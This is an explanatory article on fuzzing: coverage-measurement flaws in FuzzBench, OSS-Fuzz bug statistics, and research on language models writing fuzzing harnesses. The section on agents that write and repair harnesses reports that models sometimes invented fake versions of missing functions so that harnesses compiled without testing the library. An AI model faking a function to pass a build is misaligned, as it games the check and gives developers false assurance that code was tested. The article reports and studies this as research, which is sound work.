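In one coverage report for SQLite, a single branch appeared to have run about 18 quintillion times. To save time, Clang's coverage tool counts only how often a program checks a condition and how often the condition is true, then subtracts the second number from the first to find how often it is false. Two parts of SQLite had updated the same counter at once, and one update was lost. The tool therefore calculated 1,534 − 1,535 = −1, which wrapped round to the largest number it can store. As a result, a branch can count as covered when no input ever ran it.

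FuzzBench may also credit some fuzzers with coverage from files they never tested. It runs every file in the folder where a fuzzer saves its inputs, but AFL++ and LibAFL also keep records of their own progress there. If running one of these records executes new code, the fuzzer's measured coverage rises. Honggfuzz and libFuzzer store their records elsewhere, so their coverage isn't inflated this way. Someone had already reported the problem to FuzzBench's developers, but it remained unfixed.

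The order of the inputs can also affect which code runs. HarfBuzz, a library for arranging text, simulates running out of memory at points that depend on what it has done before. FuzzBench runs the saved inputs in order of size instead of the order in which the fuzzer made them, so the simulated failures occur in different places.

Holl and colleagues published their plan before running the full experiment, so they could not yet say whether these errors change any rankings. The errors may be tiny compared with the differences between very different fuzzers, but even a small error could change the order on programs where the leading fuzzers are within half a percent of each other.

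### Whether the service still runs

It is unclear whether Google still ran experiments for outside researchers in 2025 and 2026. FuzzBench's *2024-06-07-bases-aflpp report* (2024) covers only AFL++ and is marked as unfinished. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the project as active, with 297 open issues and its last code change in February.

FuzzBench's undated instructions, *Running an experiment*, still tell most users to submit their fuzzer to the service. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues described the service as free to use on Google's cloud, and Madadi and colleagues wrote that Google supported it with computing power. These descriptions suggest that Google had not formally closed the service, but they don't show that it was still processing new requests.

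No comparable free service seems to have replaced it. Researchers can run the FuzzBench software themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did for some of their experiments, but they have to provide the computers. GreenBench, a benchmark based on FuzzBench, needs less computing because it runs much shorter trials, though on many more programs. According to Madadi and colleagues, its developers found that rankings from 15-minute trials had an agreement of 0.83 with those from 23-hour trials. That would let far more researchers run coverage experiments, although trials that short would miss most of the bugs that take hours to find.

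## The production record of OSS-Fuzz

FuzzBench takes its standard programs from OSS-Fuzz, a free service on which Google continuously fuzzes open-source software. Google runs OSS-Fuzz to find bugs, not to compare fuzzers, but the service's bug tracker records what fuzzing finds over many years in software that people use.

Google introduced OSS-Fuzz on 1 December 2016 in *Announcing OSS-Fuzz*. At first the service used one fuzzer, libFuzzer, and one sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, and tried about four trillion inputs a week. Projects could apply if they had many users or if important infrastructure depended on them. OSS-Fuzz now also uses AFL++ and Honggfuzz. According to Google's description of ClusterFuzz, the system that runs the fuzzers, OSS-Fuzz runs on 100,000 virtual machines.

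### From harness to closed report

Google's *Architecture* and *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describe how the service handles a bug:

1. A project's developers, or outside volunteers, write harnesses and instructions for building the software.
2. OSS-Fuzz keeps rebuilding the project from its current code, with sanitizers, and passes the harnesses to ClusterFuzz.
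3. ClusterFuzz runs the fuzzers and gives more computing power to harnesses that are still reaching new code.
4. When an input causes a crash, ClusterFuzz compares the crash with earlier ones, mainly by its top stack frames. If the crash looks new, it shortens the input as far as it can.
5. It runs the input on older builds to find out when the crash first appeared. By trying the middle build first and then halving the remaining range each time, it can search 1,000 builds in about ten runs.
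6. It files a private report and notifies the developers.
7. It keeps trying the input on new builds, and closes the report when the input no longer causes a crash.
8. The report becomes public once ClusterFuzz has verified the fix or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. Google used to wait until 30 days after a fix.

Report number 20000, a typical example, concerns an integer overflow in binutils that entered the code between 17 and 19 December 2019. ClusterFuzz reported it on 10 January 2020, verified a fix the next day and published the report a month later. In a faster case in 2016, OSS-Fuzz found a buffer overflow in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices, a few hours after the faulty change. The developer fixed it and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix within a day.

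A closed report doesn't always mean someone fixed the bug. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, point out that the input may have stopped crashing because developers removed the feature or changed something else. Some reports were false alarms, for example because the harness simulated a situation that can't occur.

Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached AI-written patches to some reports (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). The patches cover memory errors in C and C++ projects, and during the test phase Google engineers review each one before sending it.

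### Google's totals

Google has published running totals since the launch. The second row below comes from Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), and the February 2023 row comes from Google's *Taking the next step* (2023). The rows for January 2021, June 2021, August 2023 and May 2025 come from versions of the project's front page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

| As of | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Counted |
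|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Several | 150 | Not given | When found |
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 | 264 (potential) | When found |
| January 2021 | 375 | Over 25,000 | Not given | When found |
| June 2021 | 500 | Over 30,000 | Not given | When found |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | Over 8,800 | When fixed |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | Over 36,000 | Over 10,000 | When fixed |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | Over 50,000 | Over 13,000 | When fixed |

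The total seems to fall after June 2021 because Google switched from counting bugs found to counting bugs fixed. The June 2021 count may also be somewhat inflated. The front page linked it to a search of the bug tracker that excluded duplicates and rejected reports but apparently included failed builds.

The May 2025 total is the newest. It was still on Google's OSS-Fuzz front page in August 2026, and Kilian and Ingram mention only "tens of thousands of bugs". The number of projects has probably grown since May 2025. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, an undated article that discusses vulnerabilities from 2025, reports more than 1,300 projects.

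### What the reports contain

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 public reports on 316 projects, dated May 2016 to October 2020. They sorted the most common faults by the harm they are likely to do:

| Faults | Main danger | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, running out of memory, null pointers, stack overflows, memory leaks, aborts | The program stops or slows down | 12,316 | 52% |
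| Integer overflows, failed assertions, undefined shifts, division by zero | Varies | 5,613 | 23% |
| Reading outside a buffer, or reading uninitialised or freed memory | Secrets leak | 3,232 | 14% |
| Writing outside a buffer | An attacker may take control | 438 | 2% |

The typical OSS-Fuzz bug is therefore much less serious than a reader might assume from the total of over 50,000, but 438 overflows of the most dangerous kind is still a lot for software this widely used.

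Ding and Le Goues could find CVE numbers for only 98 of the reports. OSS-Fuzz had clearly found far more than 98 vulnerabilities, so a low CVE count is as poor a measure of a fuzzer's effectiveness as the high counts in academic papers.

About 13 percent of the bugs were flaky, meaning that the input didn't reliably reproduce the crash. ClusterFuzz reports such crashes only if they are very frequent. Developers had left 86 percent of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12 percent of the others. Kilian and Ingram say that OSS-Fuzz has a "near-zero false positive rate". This may be true of reproducible crashes, but a developer who can't reproduce a crash can't easily tell whether it is a false positive.

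Some bugs also block further fuzzing. If a program crashes on almost every input, the fuzzer can't reach the code past the crash. ClusterFuzz checked some bugs for this problem and labelled 11 percent of them "fuzz blockers". Developers took a median of 12 days to fix a blocker, compared with four for other bugs. Until they fix a blocker, a project with working harnesses can still get little useful fuzzing.

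### Five days or 324 days

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of five days to detect a bug, and that developers then took a median of 5.3 days to fix it. Ninety percent of the fixes came within 90 days.

Many bugs took much longer than the median to find or fix. Ding and Le Goues describe both times as exponentially distributed, which would mean a bug has the same chance of being found or fixed each day, but their figures rule this out for fixes. If fix times were exponentially distributed with a median of 5.3 days, only about one bug in 130,000 would take longer than 90 days to fix, but about one in ten did.

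Keller and colleagues instead measured the time from a bug's introduction to its fix, and got a median of 324 days. They started with 44,102 reports from before March 2022, covering 562 projects. For each report, they looked for the change that fixed the bug, such as one that mentioned the report's number or edited a function in the stack trace. They then used the project's history to find the previous change to the lines that the fix altered, and treated it as the origin of the bug.

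The two studies differ mainly because ClusterFuzz can search only the builds it has, while a project's history may go back decades. Suppose a programmer made a mistake in 2012, the project joined OSS-Fuzz in January 2018, and ClusterFuzz found the bug four days later. Keller and colleagues would give the bug a lifespan of about six years. ClusterFuzz would have no build from before 2018, so its records couldn't show that the bug was older. Of the 8,114 bugs that Keller and colleagues could trace, 47 percent were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

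The five-day figure is the better guide to how quickly OSS-Fuzz catches new mistakes, and the 324-day figure is the better guide to how long users were exposed. Both figures are approximate because Keller and colleagues could calculate a lifespan for only 18 percent of the reports, and their method gives the wrong origin for a bug if the fix only hides it.

They compare their result with an earlier study in which security bugs had a median lifespan of 438 days, and conclude that OSS-Fuzz has probably shortened lifespans. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two studies cover different projects and different kinds of bugs. It also leaves out every bug that OSS-Fuzz hasn't found, and those bugs are still getting older.

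Bug reports became less frequent over time in 532 of the 562 projects, or 95 percent. Much of the decline comes from the backlog of old bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds when a project joins, so not all of it is evidence that fuzzing makes software better. When Keller and colleagues left out the bugs they knew predated a project's joining, reports declined in only 278 of 536 projects, or 52 percent. The projects were growing, so a steady number of new bugs could still mean fewer bugs per line of code.

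Ding and Le Goues found that many large projects had long quiet periods interrupted by sudden bursts of bug reports, so a few months without reports is not good evidence that a program has no bugs left.

Ding and Le Goues suggest five days as a fair length for trials that compare fuzzers, because OSS-Fuzz typically takes that long to detect a bug. But ClusterFuzz may use many machines on a project and start from inputs collected over years, so five days on it are not equivalent to five days on one processor core. Still, if detection typically takes five days, the usual 24-hour trial probably misses many bugs that fuzzers find in practice.

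### What twice as many machines would find

When OSS-Fuzz stops finding bugs in a program, Google could simply use more machines. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk argue in *Fuzzing* (2020) that this quickly becomes very expensive. In their model, bug *i* has a fixed chance *pᵢ* of being triggered by each input, and the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is:

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

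The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *n* inputs triggers bug *i*. Doubling the number of machines doubles *n* for the same running time.

Suppose that one machine would trigger bug A eight times a day on average, bug B four times, bug C twice, and so on, with each bug half as easy to trigger as the one before. These are the chances of finding each bug within a day:

| Bug | Average triggers on one machine | One machine | Two machines | Four machines |
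|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 2 | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| D | 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| E | 1/2 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| F | 1/4 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| G | 1/8 | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| H | 1/16 | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| Expected total, including rarer bugs | | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Each doubling of the number of machines gives every bug the chance of being found that the bug above it had before, so the expected total rises by one. Finding ten more bugs in a day would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many machines. Finding the same bugs sooner takes far fewer machines, because two machines find in half a day what one finds in a day.

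Doubling the machines can find more than one additional bug. In one of Böhme and Falk's simulations, 1,000 bugs were spread over 32 such halvings in difficulty, so each doubling found about 31 more. Either way, the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs found, because each doubling finds the same number of bugs but adds twice as many machines as the last. The rule fails if all bugs are equally hard to find or if only one is left. When only one is left and the chance of finding it is small, doubling the machines nearly doubles that chance.

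Böhme and Falk tested this on almost 300 programs, including 263 from OSS-Fuzz, using libFuzzer and AFL. Each time the number of machines doubled, the number of vulnerabilities found and the code coverage usually rose by no more than they had at the previous doubling. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Böhme and Falk simulated the machines in this experiment by running each fuzzer on one core and dividing all the times by the number of machines. Their finding that 512 machines need only 1/512 of the time to find the same bugs is therefore true by construction. Their finding about new bugs is a real result, but strictly it concerns longer runs, not more machines. LibFuzzer also stopped at the first crash, so the vulnerability counts show how many programs crashed, not how many bugs a fuzzer found in each.

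The simulation assumes that all machines share their discoveries immediately. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 real fuzzers in parallel without sharing, the fuzzers did little better than 32 black-box fuzzers. Finding bugs in practice therefore probably takes more computing power than the rule suggests.

The paper also applies the rule to Google. Suppose 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five new critical bugs, and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month on twice as many machines as Google used. Böhme and Falk estimate that the attacker has at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another critical bug.

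The figure of 15 percent seems to be a mistake. It is 1 / 6.6, where 6.6 is the number of doublings in a hundredfold increase, and it leaves out the five bugs that the increase found. Each doubling found an average of 5 / 6.6, or about 0.75 bugs, so the attacker should expect to find about 0.75 more. If each bug is found independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is a little over half. Google's effort would therefore give less protection than the paper suggests, although the attacker would still need five million machines.

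Better fuzzers and harnesses can avoid this problem because they change the chances *pᵢ*. New code also brings new bugs, many of them easy to find. The growth in Google's totals therefore probably comes more from new projects, new harnesses and new code than from extra machines.

### Code that no harness reaches

Serious bugs can survive for years in projects that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously. GitHub's article describes several cases and tries to explain them. Its author, a member of the company's security team, found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024 in GStreamer, a media framework that Ubuntu uses to play videos and make thumbnails. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years.

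GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19 percent of its code. By comparison, the compression library bzip2 had 93 percent coverage, and OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. OSS-Fuzz had therefore never run most of GStreamer's code, and adding machines would have helped little. Some other projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them at all, although their developers may believe that it is.

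A colleague of the article's author showed that opening one malicious file in the document viewer Evince could let an attacker take over an Ubuntu computer. Evince reads PDF files with the library Poppler, which had 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. But the flaw was in DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, which the OSS-Fuzz build did not include although Evince came with it by default.

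GitHub adds that the Poppler harnesses get little feedback from other libraries Poppler uses, such as FreeType. This is less worrying than the DjVuLibre case because OSS-Fuzz has tested FreeType separately since 2016. OSS-Fuzz could still miss bugs that occur only when Poppler uses FreeType in an unusual way.

Researchers found new vulnerabilities in Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, after it had been fuzzed continuously for more than three years. GitHub says they were missed because people tend to fuzz the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes them. Attackers can reach the writing code too, for example through a website that converts uploaded images.

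OpenSSL already had fuzzing harnesses, but it still contained a flaw that was about two decades old. Google's team found the flaw in 2024 using a harness written by a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

### Bugs in code that fuzzers do reach

High coverage would not have revealed every bug. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number taken from the request, so it crashes only if that number is 4,312. A fuzzer ran this line 1,910 times without finding the bug. The libpng bug in Magma that appears only at one particular image width is similar. Tools that extract constants from comparisons don't help here, because the program never compares the number with 4,312.

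GitHub suggests also rewarding the fuzzer for new values of important variables, by dividing the possible values into ranges and treating each range as a separate branch. Narrow ranges make the fuzzer more likely to hit the right value, but they also fill its queue with inputs, so someone has to choose which variables to track.

Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and the time they spend on it, because they depend on running huge numbers of inputs. AFL's size limit is one megabyte, but one vulnerability in libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes. A bug in Poppler occurs when a 32-bit counter overflows after about 4.3 billion steps. The input that demonstrates it takes 12 hours to run, while fuzzers usually allow well under a second. Such a slow attack is unrealistic, but GitHub notes that many other bugs take a few seconds to trigger, which is too long for most fuzzers.

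Other faults never cause a crash. A program that shows one user's files to another may run normally, and general-purpose sanitizers have no rules for who should see which file. Fuzzing can find some logic errors, but only if someone knows what the right answer is and writes a check for it into the harness. By May 2017, OSS-Fuzz had found one such error, an arithmetic error in OpenSSL.

Keller and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz's reports with the CVEs for the same projects, which gives a rough idea of how much OSS-Fuzz misses. The CVEs fell into 41 named classes in a standard catalogue of weaknesses, and OSS-Fuzz's reports matched only five of them. The missing classes included faulty permission checks, weak encryption and database injection.

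The real overlap is larger, because Keller and colleagues did not match timeouts or out-of-memory errors to any class. Ding and Le Goues match both to "uncontrolled resource consumption", and the two faults make up 26 percent of the reports they studied. Google also announced in September 2022, after the data for both studies ended, that it had started looking for wider classes of vulnerabilities.

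### The share that OSS-Fuzz misses

Keller and colleagues also found that only 9.2 percent of OSS-Fuzz's bugs had the same type as a published CVE in the same project, and concluded that fuzzers are far from comprehensive. The conclusion is probably right, but this percentage doesn't support it. It is the share of fuzzing bugs that resemble a CVE, whereas measuring what fuzzing misses would require the share of CVEs that fuzzing found or could have found. A fuzzer that found every CVE and also thousands of harmless timeouts would have a low percentage.

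The OSS-Fuzz tracker counts the bugs that were found, but as with any ordinary software, the total number of bugs is unknown. GitHub's cases prove that some bugs remain, but we can't use them to estimate how many, because the GitHub author chose them for being striking.

Searches by other methods suggest that open-source software as a whole contains many vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities that its language models found in important projects within six months. But people had checked only about 6,000 of the candidates, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the projects were in OSS-Fuzz.

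Researchers could estimate OSS-Fuzz's miss rate for memory errors by collecting the ones that other people have reported in OSS-Fuzz projects. For each error, they would check whether the project was already being fuzzed when the bug existed, whether a harness reached the faulty code, and whether OSS-Fuzz had reported the bug first. The estimate would still be too low if the bugs that OSS-Fuzz misses are also the hardest for other people to find.

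## Harnesses written by language models

Much of the code that OSS-Fuzz misses is code that no harness calls. Google (2023) estimated that the service reached only about 30 percent of an average project's code, and considered adding harnesses the best remedy. But OSS-Fuzz still depended on people to write them, and whoever writes a harness has to work out which functions handle outside data, what each expects, and what the harness must do before and after calling it. The people who know this are often volunteers with little time.

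Google therefore tested whether a language model could write harnesses. The harnesses its model wrote for tinyxml2, a small XML library, would have taken a person at least a day. At that rate, one person would need about four working years to cover all 1,000 projects.

### How OSS-Fuzz-Gen works

Google's system is called OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, published the first full description of its design. It uses several agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a compiler or a debugger:

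1. A program called Fuzz Introspector looks for functions that the existing harnesses rarely or never reach.
2. The system writes a prompt about one such function. It includes the function's definition, the data types it uses, code that calls it, and the project's unit tests.
3. An agent writes a harness, and the system compiles it.
4. If the harness doesn't compile, the agent receives the error messages and tries again.
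5. A fuzzer runs the finished harness.
6. If the program crashes, a second agent investigates whether the fault lies in the program or in the harness. If it doesn't crash, a third agent reads the coverage report and suggests improvements.
7. A fourth agent revises the harness, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the system finds what it considers a real bug, when coverage stops rising, or after a fixed number of rounds.

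The system also compares the lines the new harness reaches with those that human-written harnesses already reach, so it counts only new coverage. In 2023, the model only wrote harnesses and fixed compilation errors. By November 2024, it could also fix problems that appeared when a harness ran, and sort the crashes. A harness costs less than a dollar to generate.

### What Google found

At first, none of the generated code compiled. After Google's team improved the prompts, coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percent, depending on the project. On tinyxml2, Google's main example, it rose from 38 to 69 percent of lines. That is a gain of 31 percentage points, so it was apparently also the best result. In OpenSSL, a generated harness rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a flaw in code that no harness had covered before. The flaw was already public, so this was weaker evidence than a new bug would have been.

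Google (2024) released the system as open source in January 2024. By then it had found two new vulnerabilities, one in cJSON and one in libplist, according to Dark Reading. In November, Google (2024) reported that generated harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage in 272 projects, an average of about 1,400 per project. The largest gain in a single project was from 77 lines to 5,434.

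These harnesses had led to 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. The best known is CVE-2024-9143, the two-decade-old OpenSSL flaw mentioned in the previous section. It can make OpenSSL write outside a buffer, and its severity is medium, at 4.3 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2024). Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. Google believes the existing harnesses could not have found it.

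One of the new bugs was in a cJSON function that already had a human-written harness. Google explains that the same lines of code can behave differently under different settings, so a second harness can be useful even for code that fuzzers already cover.

Google's results show that generated harnesses can find bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, but not that the model writes better harnesses than people do, because nobody wrote new harnesses by hand for the same functions. The newest figures, from Amusuo and colleagues in October 2025, are 30 previously unknown bugs and vulnerabilities and a coverage gain of 98.42 percent in phmap, a C++ library. The bug count is up only slightly from 26, although the published count may lag behind the real one.

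### The first large controlled study

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are They?*, measured how often models succeed. They took 86 functions from 30 C projects in OSS-Fuzz and had five models write 736,430 harnesses for them. A function counted as solved if at least one harness for it worked. These are the numbers solved by three of the models, with up to 40 attempts per function except in the first row:

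| Information given to the model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | WizardCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name, one attempt | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Function name | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Declaration | 41 | 29 | 23 |
| Declaration and documentation | 40 | 22 | 24 |
| Declaration and example code | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| Declaration, then error messages | 57 | 47 | 24 |
| All of these | 78 | 68 | 48 |

The models are long outdated, but the results are still informative. GPT-3.5 given all the available information solved far more functions than GPT-4 given only the declaration. Examples helped much more than documentation, which was missing for 37 of the functions and rarely explained how to prepare the arguments.

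When a model succeeds once in 40 attempts, its users need a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues first compiled each harness and fuzzed it for a minute. They rejected it if coverage didn't rise or if the program crashed, unless the crash came from a known bug. For 29 of the 86 functions, they also had to write special checks by hand. Some harnesses, for example, ran without errors but tested almost nothing, because they passed random file names to a function that should have received random file contents.

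They then compared generated harnesses with the human-written ones from OSS-Fuzz in five 24-hour trials. In most cases, the generated harnesses did as well or better in both coverage and crashes. The comparison favoured the models because it included only functions that both GPT-4 and WizardCoder had solved, and the hand-written checks had already removed the bad harnesses. For 15 of the 78 functions that the models had solved, the human-written harnesses also checked whether the library's answers were right, which none of the generated ones did, so they could find errors that don't cause a crash.

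### Agents that write and repair harnesses

Later systems automate more of this process, and some fail in new ways. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes invent missing functions so that the harness compiles. More than ten of the study's 56 harnesses contained such fakes. If a fake replaces the function under test, the harness calls a function with the right name but never tests the library.

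Yang and colleagues added a check for fakes, better tools for searching the code, and separate handling for different kinds of compilation error. With three attempts per function, their version succeeded on 87 percent of 65 C functions and 81 percent of 178 C++ functions, about 20 percent better than earlier systems. They also tested Sherpa, which has a general coding agent do the whole job. Sherpa produced working harnesses for nine of 85 functions, far fewer than systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps.

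QuartetFuzz, the system in Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, has an agent attack its own harness before any real fuzzing begins. The agent looks for likely mistakes in the harness, such as a missing size check, and writes inputs that would expose them. Sheng and colleagues compared it with two earlier systems and with human-written harnesses on 100 functions, using ten trials of ten minutes each. The last row below is calculated from the other two:

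| | Human | QuartetFuzz | PromeFuzz | OSS-Fuzz-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a working harness | 100 | 96 | 74 | 64 |
| Average line coverage, failures counted as zero | 17.7% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Average line coverage of working harnesses | 17.7% | 18.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

Most of the gap between the systems comes from functions for which the older systems produced no working harness. When they did produce one, it covered nearly as much code, but those functions may have been easier. All trials started without seeds, which developers normally provide.

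*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only a library's source code. The system's agents build the library, find seeds, write harnesses and judge the crashes, at an average cost of $3.17 per library. It completed all five runs on each of 20 libraries without help, whereas people needed five to 12 hours to set up a new library for the older systems. This suggests that Sherpa's failure was not a general limit of agents, although FuzzAgent's agents have specialised tools for building, fuzzing and debugging.

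Across the 20 libraries, FuzzAgent covered 179,619 branches, 45 percent more than the human-written harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, although on OpenSSL it covered only 18,227 to their 35,983. FuzzAgent also found 102 new bugs, while the OSS-Fuzz harnesses found none. That difference is weak evidence that the human-written harnesses were worse, because OSS-Fuzz had been running them for years and developers had presumably fixed the bugs it found.

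### Crashes that are not bugs

A harness that misuses a library can cause a crash that no real program would. Amusuo and colleagues give an example from LibRaw, a library that reads camera files. One of its internal functions needs a complete image description, which other parts of LibRaw have already prepared. A generated harness passed it up to 2,048 random bytes instead. The function used some of these bytes as memory addresses and crashed. If the rest of LibRaw always passes a valid description, no camera file can cause this crash.

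OSS-Fuzz-Gen is especially prone to false crashes like this one. Existing harnesses often cover a library's public functions, so OSS-Fuzz-Gen targets functions deeper inside the library, which normally receive data the program has already checked.

Other false crashes are much harder to recognise. Lyu and colleagues describe one in libaom, a video library. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the harness reserved 10,000 bytes for brightness and 2,500 for each of two colour layers. These sizes are correct for the I420 format, which stores colour at lower resolution. But the harness also let the fuzzer choose I444, which needs 10,000 bytes for every layer. With I444, libaom read past the end of the colour data, and AddressSanitizer reported a buffer overflow several function calls deep inside the library. PromeFuzz wrongly classified the crash as a bug in libaom.

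Published rates of false crashes vary enormously, partly because researchers count at different stages:

| System | What was counted | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | All crashes, as judged by the system | 4,835 | 70% |
| QuartetFuzz | Crashes before sorting, as judged by the system | 81 | 54% |
| QuartetFuzz | Reports sent to developers | 42 | 5% |
| PromptFuzz | Suspected bugs after filtering | 89 | 94% |
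| PromeFuzz | Suspected bugs after filtering | 316 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | Suspected bugs after filtering | 439 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | Suspected bugs after filtering | 128 | 20% |

The two rows for QuartetFuzz describe the same deployment on 23 projects. Its agents blamed the harness for 44 of the 81 crashes and fixed those harnesses. The researchers reported the other 37 crashes and five more found later with better seeds. Developers confirmed or fixed 29 of these 42, rejected two, and had not yet judged the other 11. Of the 31 reports they had judged, 6 percent were false.

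The last four rows come from FuzzAgent's developers, who judged the suspected bugs by hand. They found that one of PromeFuzz's 316 suspected bugs was real. According to Sheng and colleagues, PromeFuzz's own paper reported that 89.7 percent were real after filtering. The two evaluations may have used different models, libraries and settings, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable guide to how PromeFuzz would do elsewhere.

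Automatically generated harnesses also caused false crashes before language models wrote them. Sheng and colleagues cite NEXZZER, which generates harnesses without a language model and dismisses 94 percent of its crashes as misuse of the library.

Developers have to investigate false bug reports, and many have become wary of them. When Sheng and colleagues offered generated harnesses and bug reports to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58 percent never replied. Among those that did, the main concern was that earlier automated tools had sent them convincing reports of bugs that turned out to be in the harness.

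### How to reduce false crashes

Amusuo and colleagues used 1,555 functions to test both preventing false crashes and filtering them out. To prevent them, one agent worked out the rules for calling each function, such as the minimum size of a buffer, and gave them to the agent that wrote the harness. This reduced crashes by only 2 to 8 percent. To filter them, another agent studied the code that calls the function and judged whether the crash could happen when the program runs normally. This cut the number of reported crashes by 57 to 61 percent. A filter can also discard real bugs, so the reduction doesn't show how accurate the filter is.

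Lyu and colleagues' analysis of PromeFuzz's 315 false alarms helps explain why filtering is difficult. In 239 cases, the model needed the contents of memory at the time of the crash but had only the code and the list of function calls. In another 55, it lacked the relevant rule for using the library. In only 21 cases, the model had enough information but reached the wrong conclusion. FuzzAgent therefore runs each crash in a debugger, examines the data involved and then looks up the rules for that data. In the libaom example, this would show that the image was marked as I444 but had the memory layout of I420. *Orion* (2025) also describes an agent that separates harness faults from real ones and writes a minimal program to reproduce each real crash.

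A better model also helps. When Lyu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with the stronger GLM-5.2, the new model identified 14 of 20 false alarms that FuzzAgent had missed.

Maintainers sometimes reject a bug report even when its analysis is right. FuzzAgent reported that the video library libvpx could run out of memory, but the maintainers closed the report because the format allows images of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. The agent had no documentation showing that they considered this acceptable.

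The simplest filter discards any harness that crashes within its first minute, since a well-tested library shouldn't fail so quickly. Zhang and colleagues used this rule, but they had already collected the known bugs so they could make exceptions for them. On a library that nobody has fuzzed, the same rule would discard the harnesses that find the easiest bugs.

Triggering a bug without the harness is one way to confirm that it is real. Lyu and colleagues did this for seven of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom, using the library's own command-line tools.

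### Harnesses that hide bugs

A faulty harness can also miss bugs, and this is harder to notice because nothing crashes. *Machine Learning for Vulnerability Detection as Target Oracle* (2025) describes harnesses GPT-4 wrote for a function that saves images. The function was suspected of releasing the same memory twice, which happens only with a large enough image. GPT-4 had limited the image size, probably to avoid running out of memory, so the fuzzer could never trigger the bug. The researchers had to tell the model to remove the limit.

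Coverage can hide a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the compression library zlib that compresses data but never sets the optional file header. The main compression function, deflate, counts as covered, but the code for headers never runs, whatever input the fuzzer generates, because another function has to set the header first. A system that counts only which functions a harness calls would mark this harness as finished. FuzzAgent detects the missing branch and writes a harness that makes the calls in the right order.

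Human-written harnesses have such faults too, so they are a useful but imperfect standard of comparison. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to audit 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was running and reported 53 faults, of which developers confirmed 45. One OpenSSL harness called functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer found an error that had been in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, for more than 25 years.

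### Harnesses in the training data

Zhang and colleagues chose functions that already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, and acknowledge that GPT-4's training data may have included some of those harnesses. They removed existing harnesses from the example code in their prompts, but this couldn't undo any exposure during training. They point out that many generated harnesses used functions missing from the originals and had a different style, with more comments. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still have learned the hard part from the originals, such as which functions to call first, and generated the rest in a different style.

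The same doubt applies to the 100 functions that Sheng and colleagues used. In one experiment, their system was given a description that didn't name the function to fuzz, and it chose the same function as the human in 35 of 40 cases. The model could have done this by working out the answer from the code or by remembering the harness.

Google's new coverage is better evidence in this respect, because a project's existing harnesses don't reach that code, so a model can't reach it by copying them. The model may still have been trained on other programs that use the same functions, but a human who writes a harness may have seen such programs too.

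### What the model contributes

A language model wrote the harness used to find CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL, and an ordinary fuzzer then found the input that triggered it. Google less precisely described the flaw as one of the first vulnerabilities in critical software "discovered by LLMs". The new harness mattered a great deal, since years of fuzzing with the older ones had not found the flaw. The next section covers systems in which a model searches for the bug itself.

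Lyu and colleagues' experiments make it possible to separate some of these contributions:

| Version of FuzzAgent | Branches covered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, 24 hours | 179,619 | |
| Another 24 hours of fuzzing | 184,840 | +3% |
| Stronger language model | 212,187 | +18% |
| No coverage feedback to the agents | 146,508 | −18% |

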